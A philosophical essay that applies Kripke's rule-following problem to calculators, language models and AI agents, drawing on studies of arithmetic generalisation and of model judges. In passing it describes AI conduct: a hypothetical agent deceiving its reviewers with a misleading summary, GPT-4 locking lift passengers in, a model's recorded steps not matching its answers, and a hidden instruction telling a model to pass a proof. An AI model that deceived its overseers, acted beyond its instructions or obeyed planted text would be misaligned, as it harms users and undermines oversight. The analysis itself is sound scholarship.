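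Price still distinguishes between two kinds of representation. The needle of a fuel gauge varies with the amount of fuel in the tank, and some sentences vary with a speaker's surroundings in much the same way. He calls this *e-representation*. A sentence is an *i-representation* if it belongs to a network of sentences, for example because people infer some of them from others. "There are five apples in the bowl" is both, while "stealing is wrong" is probably only an i-representation.

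The gauge doesn't help against the sceptic, though. The needle's movements so far fit the hypothesis that it shows the fuel level, but they also fit the hypothesis that it shows the fuel level until some date and the temperature after that. To exclude the second hypothesis, Price would have to say what the needle is for, and the sceptic can ask what settles that. Price would presumably refuse to look for a special fact, as Kripke's Wittgenstein does. He thinks an expressivist should ask how people use a word like "refers" and why it is useful to them. For an expressivist, asking what reference itself consists in is a category mistake. By that standard, Gibbard shouldn't have accepted Hattiangadi's question.

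### What is left to disagree about

If these replies work, an irrealist can say nearly everything a realist says. He can say that it is a fact that Jones means addition, that a sum of two million-digit numbers has an answer before anyone works it out, and that if everyone answered 5 to 68 + 57, they would all be wrong. People ordinarily say such things, and he has promised to leave ordinary talk as it is. So he can agree with the realist, against the keeping-in-step view, that a verdict may be correct whether or not anyone endorses it.

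The irrealist and the realist still disagree about what explains what. To explain why people say there are five apples in the bowl, one has to mention the apples. A realist about rules thinks that explaining why people say "Jones means addition" likewise requires mentioning what Jones means. On this view, Jones gives sums because he means addition, and other people notice what he means. The irrealist may also say "because he means addition" in everyday conversation. But when he explains why people talk about meaning at all, he mentions only their inclination to give the same answers and their need to rely on one another.

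This disagreement is real, but it doesn't affect whether 125 is correct. It also matters less when the realist is a non-reductionist like McDowell, who doesn't try to explain meaning in other terms either. The two sides then disagree only about whether an outsider could explain, without mentioning what anyone means, why people talk about meaning.

Šumonja claims that facts about meaning exist because people say so. An irrealist who wants to respect ordinary talk should be careful with that "because". People ordinarily say that Jones means addition, but they don't usually think that saying so makes it true.

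### Facts about who agrees with whom

The arguments about truth and truth conditions don't directly affect the reduction, the view that 125 is correct because it is the answer people give or would give. On this view, there are facts about correctness, and they depend on people. Butler would call this anti-realism, not irrealism. But the view requires facts about agreement, and it is hard to see how its defender can have them.

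A clerk who writes "125" and one who writes "CXXV" agree, although their marks look different. If agreeing is making the same judgment, then what the clerks mean has to be settled before they can agree, and their agreement can't be what gives their words meaning. The defender might instead say that agreeing is only producing matching sounds or marks, but two marks can match in shape even if nobody is following a rule.

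But the sceptic can invent a relation called *quagreement*. For all the sums people have done so far, two answers quagree if and only if they agree. For any other sum, "125" quagrees with "5" and not with "125". Kripke only describes when people call an answer correct, so he can reply that one has to describe a practice in some language. Someone who thinks that agreement *makes* an answer correct has to explain why quagreement doesn't. They could use Lewis's idea that agreement is a more natural relation than quagreement. But if natural similarities can settle what counts as agreement in a new case, it is unclear why they can't also settle what counts as adding, without the community.

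Reducing correctness to agreement raises a further problem if the view applies to every word, including "agree". Suppose Smith and Jones write down their answers to a new sum in separate rooms. On this view, it is correct to say that their answers agree only if other people would agree that they do. Whether those people would agree is another question about agreement, so the same account applies to it, and each fact about agreement depends on another. The defender can stop this by saying that the two answers simply match, whatever anyone would say. But then "match" applies correctly to a case that nobody has judged, and he needs a reason why "granite" can't also apply correctly to rock on the Pacific floor that nobody has judged.

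A finitist can't say that Smith and Jones already agree, because on his view whether they agree has no correct answer until somebody gives a verdict on it. Whether somebody has given a verdict is also a new case, so it has no correct answer until somebody gives a verdict on that too.

Someone who holds the licence view avoids this regress. He says people are entitled to call two answers the same when they are confidently inclined to, and he doesn't look for a fact behind that entitlement. He can do this only because he doesn't claim that agreement makes any answer correct, whereas the keeping-in-step view was supposed to explain how it does.

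## Which rule does a trained AI system follow, if any?

Nobody can ask a pocket calculator what it means, as one could ask two clerks to find out whether they agree. Most people would still say that the calculator adds when it shows 125 for 68 + 57. Kripke thought that nothing in the calculator itself makes it true that it adds. He gave the argument briefly in his 1982 book and developed it in lectures in 1984, where he spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript.

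### What counts as a malfunction

Kripke was criticising functionalism, the view that a mental state is like a step in a program that different machines can run. A mechanical adder carries a 1 by turning a gear, and an electronic one does it by sending a pulse. Functionalists say both machines are carrying. Kripke asked what makes a physical process count as carrying, or as adding or multiplying.

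If a machine must be able to give the product of any two numbers to count as multiplying, then no machine with a fixed amount of memory multiplies. Such a machine can still add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to remember whether to carry. Mathematicians describe an ideal machine with unlimited memory, but Kripke points out that this "machine" is really a program. Any physical device that runs it has finite parts, sometimes makes mistakes and eventually breaks down. Its answers therefore also fit what Burgess calls *nultiplication*, a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and 0 for the rest.

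A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and a physical description of the machine leaves out what it is supposed to do. Saying that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned therefore doesn't establish that it is a multiplier. If a gear sticks and the display shows 0, the device has malfunctioned as a multiplier, but it may be working perfectly as a machine for some other function. People hardly notice this with ordinary calculators because they know what the designers intended. Kripke thought that if a calculator had fallen from the sky, nothing would determine which program it was running.

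Blackburn imagines two physically identical calculators that give the same odd answers to certain sums. The makers of the first wanted it to add but made a mistake in the hardware, while the makers of the second wanted exactly those answers. Only the first is getting its sums wrong, although both have the same dispositions. Blackburn concludes that the standard of correctness for a calculator comes from outside it. He thinks people may be different, because they also have dispositions to withdraw some answers and keep others.

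Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends Kripke by arguing that any attempt to work out from the machine itself which function it computes is circular. An observer has to ignore the machine's breakdowns to identify the function, but can recognise a breakdown only by already knowing the function. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, had argued that a minor and natural addition to the standard account of physical computation avoids this circularity. For instance, one might describe good working conditions in purely physical terms, such as a charged battery and a moderate temperature, and consider only what the machine does in those conditions.

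That would deal with a flat battery, but not with Blackburn's calculators, which both give their odd answers with charged batteries at room temperature. Whoever lists the conditions also has to explain why heat counts as interference and not as another input. Dispositionalists met the same problem when they tried to explain why Smith's failures to carry were mistakes. A defender of Stabler could say that engineers know what interferes with a calculator, but they know this because they know what calculators are for.

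Kripke's argument applies to brains as well as machines. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that no physical thing can objectively follow a rule of logic or mathematics by its physical properties alone, and a brain is a physical thing. A calculator can get its function from its makers' intentions, but nobody designed the brain to run a particular program, or at least, as Burgess says, no designer has told us which one. Even for the calculator, the sceptic asks what makes anyone's intention concern addition rather than quaddition. If no answer works, the makers have no definite function to give it.

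### When nobody wrote the program

Engineers build a language model as a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that changes the weights to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text. Some of these networks become able to add, although nobody wrote them a program for adding, chose the particular weights that do it, or designed a part to carry the 1.

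Designers' intentions still settle what counts as a hardware fault. A chip is faulty if it doesn't perform the operations on numbers that its engineers intended. But suppose the chips all work as designed and the model answers 115 to 68 + 57. If the training text contained many sums by people who forgot to carry, 115 might have been a reasonable prediction of what comes next, and so not an error by that standard, though it is a mistake for a customer checking a bill. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open. The question hardly matters for a pocket calculator, since its makers and users all want sums, but it matters more for a system that people built to predict text and now use for arithmetic.

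Training itself might give the weights a purpose. It kept some weights and changed others because of the answers they produced, somewhat as natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood well, so perhaps the weights that produce sums are *for* producing sums. Burgess denies that even hearts are for anything unless somebody designed them. Someone less strict about purposes would still face the quus problem, because training selected the weights based on only a finite number of answers.

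The developers' intentions seem a better standard, at least when the developers train a model specifically to add. They produce the examples by adding, and they would reject a model that answered 5 to 68 + 57 even if that sum was not among the examples. A calculator can be judged by its designer's intentions in the same way, but the designer also intends each part to do a particular job and can check the parts before anyone enters a sum. The trained model's developers intend only the results, and they have to test the model to see whether it produces those results.

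### Sums longer than the ones in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, ran such tests on six language models. They trained each model further on adding numbers up to a certain length, then tested it on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They also added structure that they expected to bias the models towards extending the examples correctly. One change gave the model a special code for each number and a separate component for writing out the answer. A lighter change added numerical information to the ordinary text. For one model, they also tried marking which digits belonged in the same column.

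| Model | Added structure | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | none | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | number code and separate output | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | numerical information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
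| Qwen3-0.6B | column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | numerical information | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Without added structure, each of the six models got fewer than one in six sums right once the numbers were one or two digits longer than those in training. The column markers helped most with the longest numbers, although they contain no instructions for carrying.

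The researchers also gave ten models 214 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In one problem, Janet's household produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at solving the matching problems directly (91.6% and 90.2% correct), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. Increasing the largest quantity in each problem to thirteen digits lowered those scores to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, though it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time.

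Much of this decline probably comes from the difficulty of calculating with big numbers, not from a special difficulty with formulas. Qwen3-32B did even worse on the thirteen-digit problems when it solved them directly, getting 36.4% right. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. These results are weak evidence about the AI agents that rewrote the classification of finite simple groups.

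Barman and colleagues think such failures show that a model has not acquired the rule for addition, and say that accuracy will collapse on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about anyone's answers. He grants that the woman gets every sum right and still asks what makes plus the function she means. He could ask the same about a model that never made a mistake with million-digit numbers. Failure also doesn't show that a model is computing something other than addition, just as Smith's habit of forgetting to carry didn't establish that he meant a function without carrying. The researchers can mark the long answers wrong only because they have already decided that the model is supposed to add.

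The results matter to a dispositionalist because, on the simplest version of the theory, Qwen3-0.6B without added structure computes whatever function its answers match, so all its answers to 21-digit sums are correct. To avoid this conclusion, the dispositionalist has to say which of the model's dispositions count. With a person, he could count only the answers given when sober and rested. A model's answers can depend on how someone words the question and on whether the "thinking" mode is on, and it is hard to say which of these conditions are normal for a language model without first deciding what it ought to answer.

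The added structure also affects how a system continues, but it doesn't determine whether the system continues correctly. Barman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from the column markers to a bias in how the model extends its examples. Human nature may similarly bias children towards writing 1002 after 1000. But developers could also add a marker that appears whenever a number is 57 or more, and train the model to answer 5 when it sees one. The model would then reliably give quums, which would be a success only if the developers wanted quums rather than sums.

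Barman and colleagues partly recognise this when they discuss Kripke's appeal to the community, writing that a shared practice fixes which extension is correct "without telling us what capacity produces it". Their experiments are about that capacity, and they give a good reason not to trust a model on long sums just because it is good at short ones. That warning would hold whichever answer to Kripke is right.

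### Looking inside

Researchers can examine a model's weights and internal activity far more thoroughly than they can examine a living brain. Some have found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders when divided by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. When divided by 10, 68 leaves 8 and 57 leaves 7, and 8 + 7 is 15, so the sum must end in 5. Quus also gives an answer ending in 5, so a mechanism for last digits couldn't distinguish quus from addition here. The model also needs some way to track how big the answer should be. According to Barman and colleagues, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", spread over many sets of neurons, rather than one general algorithm.

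Barman and colleagues looked for remainders, such as last digits, inside Llama-3.2-1B just before it gave its answer. After ordinary training on sums, a simple statistical readout recovered the last digits of the two numbers 87% and 98% of the time. It recovered the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Adding numerical information during training raised that figure to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. Having the last digit available inside the network is evidently not enough for adding long numbers, though the researchers say they can't fully separate trouble with the procedure from trouble with reading long numerals.

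They also found that the steps a model writes down can differ from how it arrives at its answer. They gave Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding one column at a time and asked it to record every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 sums out of 100 right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it kept writing zeros where the digits of the result should have gone, and the last line of its record implied an answer of 100000. It then answered 96460, which is the result the procedure gives when followed correctly, but the recorded steps can't have produced it. Over 1,000 sums of various lengths, the model gave 594 correct answers, and only 28 of them matched its own final record.

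Suppose researchers had a complete circuit diagram of the model and could trace how it produces every answer. They could rule out a threshold at 57 without waiting for someone to ask for 68 + 57, which they couldn't do from a list of past answers. But suppose the diagram shows that the signal for carrying a 1 fades out after the twentieth column. The model might be an adder with a weak signal, or a device that correctly computes a function that stops carrying after twenty columns. The diagram is the same in both cases, just as it would be for Blackburn's two calculators. To call the fading signal a defect, the researchers have to know what the model is supposed to do, which the diagram doesn't show.

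A follower of Lewis might disagree, arguing that addition is the more natural function and that the model's behavior comes close enough to it. Burgess compares Lewis's idea to tapping a crystal, which splits along one of its own planes even if the taps are weak and inexact. He admits that his only response to the idea is an incredulous stare. If the idea is right, the diagram could matter a good deal. A network that used one carrying mechanism for every column would be a good candidate for an adder that sometimes fails. If the network used many unrelated heuristics instead, addition would less clearly be the most natural description of what it does.

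### Nobody to hold to account

Some philosophers think that a language model wouldn't be following a rule even if it added perfectly. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that language models conform to rules without following them. A chatbot may give reasons and withdraw a claim when a user objects, as speakers do on Brandom's account, but Sambrotta calls this a simulation of assertion because nobody has taken on a commitment. Sambrotta also argues that when developers correct a model during training, they only change which words are likely to follow which, whereas a teacher who corrects a child treats her as answerable for what she said.

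Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that answerability is a position within a practice, like membership in a club, rather than an ability. Someone could speak exactly as the members do without belonging. If this is right, no test of a model's performance could show that it follows rules, and a more powerful model would be no closer to following them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

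A use theorist can reply that being answerable helps to regulate how people speak but isn't part of what their words mean. Paul Horwich holds that a word's meaning consists in regularities in its use, which one can describe without mentioning what anyone ought to say. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, draw on his account and Wilfrid Sellars's early work on language games to compare human speakers with chatbots. If the regularities are enough for meaning, and a model's use of "plus" shows the same ones as people's use, then the model means plus by it. The reply would be more convincing if the regularities picked out addition. In people, they run into the finitude and error problems, and in the models that Barman and colleagues tested, they broke down soon beyond the range of the training examples.

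Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a position between the two. Leighton argues that language models are sensitive to norms, because they track and adapt to how people use words, but not responsible to them, because they can't own a commitment or answer for it. Leighton counts the models as real participants in linguistic practice in a functional sense, but warns that treating them as responsible speakers could let the companies behind them avoid answering for the harm the models do.

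Leighton's distinction seems useful because it shows a weakness in Sambrotta's argument, which contrasts the statistical patterns in a model with the norms that human speakers grasp. A description of a speaker's neurons wouldn't mention commitments either, so describing a system statistically can't by itself show that it grasps no norms. The argument has to depend on the speaker's place among other people, as Fenoglio's does. But it then also implies that Blackburn's islander, who learned to solve his Rubik's cube with nobody to answer to, wasn't following a rule. Anyone who thinks he was needs some other reason to deny that a model follows rules. The mismatch between Qwen3-32B's answers and its recorded steps may well be such a reason, but it concerns how the model works, not its standing among people.

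Whether the model follows the rule doesn't affect whether its answer is correct. A calculator isn't accountable to anyone, but if it displays 125 for 68 + 57, its answer is still correct.

### Proofs written by language models

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that even if models became so reliable that mathematicians were tempted to trust their proofs unread, those proofs wouldn't provide properly mathematical justification. A model learns from finitely many examples, so the quus problem arises for every symbol it uses. In their example, a model treats 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it treats it as 5. They claim only that the model's output might fit a strange rule, not that the model would be following one.

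They compare trusting such a model to relying on the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a large number is almost certainly prime. Mathematicians can make the chance of error as small as they like by repeating the test, but they don't count the result as a proof.

Human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg argue that humans share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows their concepts rarely diverge. Language models lack this common background and already go wrong in ways people can't predict. Tanswell and Berg therefore present their argument as a targeted one against relying on these models, not as a general scepticism about mathematics. The results for Lucie-7B illustrate their worry, since its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 13.6% when the numbers became a digit or two longer, a drop that no one could have predicted from its record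 on shorter sums alone.

But they also want the argument to hold however reliable the models become, and it is hard to see how it can. The evidence that models behave oddly made it a targeted argument. If a model had made fewer mistakes than human mathematicians over twenty years of varied work, most of that evidence would be out of date. The model would still have a different origin from a human, and it might still diverge on line 1389, but a person might diverge too.

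Having people check the proofs is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. Tanswell and Berg borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for errors. People are bad at staying alert for something that rarely happens, so checking gets harder as the model improves. Mathematicians have also learned to look for the mistakes that other mathematicians make, but a model may go wrong in a routine passage that no competent person would get wrong, and it will write that passage in the same confident style as the rest.

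A computer can check proofs without getting bored. Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, argues that a model's unreliability "does not matter" if it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated, because a proof checker examines the result. Tanswell and Berg reply with a case where a model first translates an ordinary written proof into Lean. The translation may turn a good proof into a bad one, or a bad proof into a good proof of something trivial. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in the text telling the model to pass the proof. If someone has to check the translation, that person is again a reverse centaur, a human assisting a machine.

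This is a good objection to relying on translated proofs, but it is much weaker against what Ringer proposed. If people have stated the theorem correctly in Lean, they needn't worry about which concepts the model has picked up, because a step that relies on 2 + 2 being 5 will fail the check. They still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. For the classification of finite simple groups, that is a lot of work, but very little compared with reading the whole formal proof.

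Kripke's argument about machines also applies to the proof checker, because its hardware can fail and its code may contain mistakes. But people wrote the checker to apply particular rules of inference, so they can say what would count as a malfunction and look for one. They can also run the same proof on another machine. Nobody can do as much for the weights of the model that wrote the proof, but Ringer's arrangement doesn't require it.

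## When an AI system extends an instruction, what would make it right or wrong?

Most instructions to AI systems, unlike the rules in a proof checker, are in ordinary words, and the people who write them have thought about only a few of the cases the system will meet. Suppose a software company tells an AI agent to "delete temporary files before each release". The agent handles forty cases as everyone expected. In the forty-first it finds a cache, a file where a program keeps results so that it doesn't have to work them out again. Engineers usually treat caches as temporary because programs can usually rebuild them. The agent deletes this one, but an analyst called Maya takes her monthly figures straight from it, and rebuilding it will take two days.

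At least two rules fit the first forty cases. One is to delete whatever a program has marked as temporary, and the other is to delete working files that nobody needs any longer. They first give different answers on Maya's cache, as plus and quus do on 68 + 57. But quus is a philosopher's invention, whereas a competent engineer could have taken this instruction either way, so Lewis's idea that the more natural rule is the correct one is not much help here.

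Suppose the company asks five reviewers whether the agent followed its instruction. They may all say it didn't, or split three to two. They may not have reviewed the case yet, or they may all condemn the deletion and later change their minds.

| Position | All five say the deletion was wrong | Three say wrong, two say right | Nobody has looked | All five say wrong, then all say right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
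| Realism | Strong evidence that it was wrong | Weak evidence that it was wrong | Already right or wrong | One of the two verdicts was mistaken |
| Licence view | People may call it wrong | No agreed verdict to appeal to | Nobody may call it wrong yet | People may now say it was right all along |
| Reduction to actual agreement | Wrong | Wrong if a majority is enough, otherwise neither | Neither right nor wrong | Wrong before, right now |
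| Reduction to the agreement people would reach | Wrong, if they would stand by this in good conditions | Depends on what they would settle on | Already right or wrong, if they would agree | Right, if the second verdict came in better conditions |
| Finitism | Wrong from now on | Not settled | Not settled | Two decisions, neither of which corrects the other |

A realist can also hold that the manager who wrote the instruction left the matter open, in which case the deletion neither followed nor broke the instruction. An error theorist answers in every column that the agent neither followed nor broke its instruction, because there are no facts about what any instruction requires.

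### What follows from keeping in step

The company can still call the deletion a mistake if irrealism is true. If all five reviewers object, the agent is out of step with them, which is what being wrong means on the keeping-in-step view. They can restore the file and retrain the agent. A realist will agree that the deletion was a mistake but reject this account of why. A reviewer who has to justify her verdict will mention Maya and her figures, not the other four reviewers, much as the man sent for a yellow flower should mention its colour and not the bystanders.

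The versions that require an actual verdict have the stranger consequence that an action is neither right nor wrong until people review it. Suppose the agent deletes the file on Friday night and the reviewers meet on Monday. If an engineer notices the deletion on Saturday and reports a mistake, she is at best predicting what the reviewers will say, because there is no error yet for her to find. A defender can reply that prediction is all she needs, and a good deal of software testing probably is prediction of this kind. But the reply doesn't help with cases that nobody will ever review. An agent may delete thousands of files in a night and people may look at twenty of them, so on these versions nearly everything it does is neither right nor wrong. The realist says that an unreviewed deletion can be just as much of a mistake as a reviewed one. A defender of the version that appeals to what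 people *would* agree on can say this too.

The keeping-in-step view also makes it hard for a system to be right when all its judges disagree with it. Suppose the agent leaves the cache alone because the access log shows that Maya opens it every month, but all five reviewers, who haven't seen the log, say it should have deleted the file. The agent was wrong if their actual agreement settles the matter, but right if what counts is the agreement they would reach after reading the log, since they would presumably change their minds. But suppose the agent keeps another file because of a dependency that runs through several hundred programs, and no reviewer could understand the explanation even with help. A defender of the view would then have to imagine cleverer reviewers, and dispositionalists got into trouble when they imagined Jones with a bigger brain. For a realist, whether anybody needs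 the file doesn't depend on what the reviewers can understand.

The realist should concede, though, that it is hard to see what could make the agent right to call a file temporary if every competent speaker knew all the facts about it and still said it wasn't. Wright's 1989 proposal about the meanings of new sentences was similar. It seems much easier for a system to be right and everyone else wrong about who uses a file than about what "temporary" means.

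In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which language models acting as judges all agreed, yet look wrong. OpenAI had told its models, in published guidelines, to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of training and give only generic advice. In one test prompt, the user's friend had swallowed water and was unconscious beside a pool. While waiting for an ambulance, the user asked for detailed instructions for rescue breaths and chest compressions. Three language models gave them, and every judge marked all three answers as breaking the guideline. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges stuck to the guideline's narrow wording and missed its spirit.

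They also think OpenAI worded the guideline badly, which is a different complaint. If the wording forbids detailed advice, the judges applied it correctly and OpenAI wrote the wrong rule. If the guideline required models to help save the friend, the judges were all mistaken. A defender of the keeping-in-step view can accept the second description only by appealing to other people, nearly all of whom would approve of the instructions.

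The standard also changes when the reviewers do. Suppose the five reviewers leave and the company replaces them with people who think nobody should ever take figures from a cache. Before the next release, the agent deletes a second cache that somebody relies on, and the new reviewers approve. This isn't necessarily a problem, since companies often change their policies. But a realist can say that the first deletion was still wrong under the old instruction, while someone who equates correctness with the current reviewers' verdict can't distinguish a new instruction from a new opinion about the old one.

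He also has to accept that an agent could become right by manipulating its judges. Suppose it tells the reviewers, in a misleading summary, that nobody has opened the cache for a year, and they approve the deletion. The agent and the reviewers now agree, but most people would say that the agent deceived them and they approved the deletion by mistake. A defender who says that agreement counts only under good conditions can rule out deception, but he still has to say which conditions are good.

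All of this applies to people too. If a human engineer had deleted the cache, every row of the table would be the same. Irrealists think that no fact determined which of the two rules the engineer was following either. So irrealism gives no reason to call an AI system's extension of an instruction arbitrary unless a person's is too. Tanswell and Berg point to the biology and culture that humans share. These make a person more likely to extend an instruction as others expect, but they don't give her extension a different status.

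An irrealist about which rule someone follows can still say that an answer is incorrect by the rule of addition. If the agent reports that it deleted 68 files from one folder and 57 from another, 115 in all, Kripke's sceptic would agree that the total is incorrect by that rule. He can also agree that deleting the cache was correct by the rule about marked files and incorrect by the rule about files nobody needs. He denies only that some fact made one of these the rule in force. A finitist goes further and holds that even a rule everyone has agreed on doesn't determine in advance how it applies to a new file.

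### The goal somebody intended

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system remains competent on inputs unlike its training examples but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In the standard example, from 2022, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

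Every reward the agent had received fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end. Wittgenstein's pupil was in the same position at 1000. An observer will find the agent's behaviour absurd if they think its goal is the coin, but efficient if they think its goal is the right-hand end. Social scientists face a similar choice when people in another culture do something that looks irrational. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, recommend using the social scientists' pragmatic and pluralist methods for language models too, partly to decide when it is appropriate to call a model's behaviour irrational.

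The definition of goal misgeneralisation has to mention what the designers intended, as it does, because without an intended goal researchers could describe how the CoinRun agent generalised but couldn't say that it misgeneralised. If the designers had wanted an agent that ran to the right, this one would have generalised perfectly, and an agent that stopped for the coin would have failed. Blackburn's two calculators likewise differed only in what their makers intended.

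An irrealist will ask what fact the intention consists in. In the coin example the question seems pedantic, because the researchers attached the reward to the coin and would have told anyone who asked that the coin was the goal. Only a determined sceptic would suggest that they meant "coin until next year and wall after that".

The temporary files are a harder case, even without a sceptic's doubts. The manager who wrote the instruction never thought about caches that people rely on. If someone had asked her that day whether the agent should delete caches, she would have said yes, but she would have said no if asked whether it should delete a file that Maya needs on Monday. She had both dispositions when she wrote the instruction, and they conflict when the file Maya needs is a cache. A dispositionalist has to say which disposition determines what she meant, as he had to with the answers Jones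 gives when sober and on LSD.

If the manager were told about both the cache and Maya, she would say that the agent should keep the file. This better-informed answer is plausibly the one that counts, and most people would treat it as settling what the agent ought to do next time. It is less clear that it settles what her instruction required. She might say "That's what I meant", taking herself to be reporting the old instruction, or "I should have put in an exception", taking herself to be improving on it. If she isn't sure which to say, asking her again probably won't help.

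Courts have the same difficulty when a contract doesn't mention what has happened. Some legal scholars have argued that in such cases there is no fact about what the parties intended. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

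Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the wording of each contract. When they rewrote contracts so that the terms pointed the other way, the models' predictions changed accordingly. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models still identified it about 60% of the time, more often than any group of people did.

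A realist can use this result. Critics of an earlier paper by Arbel and Hoffman had objected that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". In this experiment, the hidden term was such a source. A model was right if it predicted that term, even if every other reader had chosen something else, so correctness didn't consist in agreement among readers. But the parties had already written the term, whereas nobody had decided anything about Maya's cache. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the same method should work for many terms the parties never drafted but might have. It would then recover what the parties *would have* written. Wittgenstein's teacher made the same kind of claim when he said that he would have answered 1002 if asked, and one can still ask why such a fact should settle what the order required.

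### Whose agreement?

Anyone who thinks correctness depends on agreement has to say whose agreement matters. The candidates for an AI system include its developers, its users, the raters paid to score its answers, the general public and other models. In the example, the release manager may be pleased with the tidy disk while Maya is furious. The raters, who don't know either of them, may have taught the agent to treat all caches alike.

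On Fenoglio's account, only the people who receive a model's output enforce its correctness, and other models' verdicts would matter only so far as people take them up. This rules out a community made up entirely of machines. It doesn't help us choose between the manager and Maya, because both receive the output.

Because the manager gave the instruction, it seems reasonable to ask her, not Maya, what it covered. Maya could still fairly complain that the deletion harmed her, even if the agent had followed the instruction exactly. Whether an agent applied an instruction correctly is a separate question from whether it should have followed the instruction at all, and developers who collect a single score from their raters may confuse the two.

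The choice of judges matters more when judges often disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models OpenAI's full model specification, which sets out how its models should behave, and asked each whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the answers non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

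In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because nothing in the outline was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it considered leaving out well-established theories inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness. They had designed the questions to force a choice between two values, so the judges would presumably agree more often about everyday requests.

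He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also found frequent disagreement about how rules apply to ordinary conversations. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five other language models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85% of them.

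He and colleagues also describe an exchange in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a lift operator that had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety and let them out only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. Few people would have extended the law that way, though its words don't obviously exclude it.

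Courts have ways of narrowing such disagreements, and He and colleagues tried some of them. They took the five rules with the most disagreement and told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced the disagreement, although some methods helped with one rule and not with another.

The reviewers of the deleted cache could do the same. They will approve the deletion if they all read "temporary files" narrowly and look at how the program marked the file, but they will probably condemn it if they all ask why the company clears out files. The company could therefore get a unanimous vote either way by choosing the method. Predictable verdicts have some value, but the company can't use the unanimous vote to show that it chose the right method. A method of interpretation is also an instruction,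 and reviewers can interpret it in different ways.

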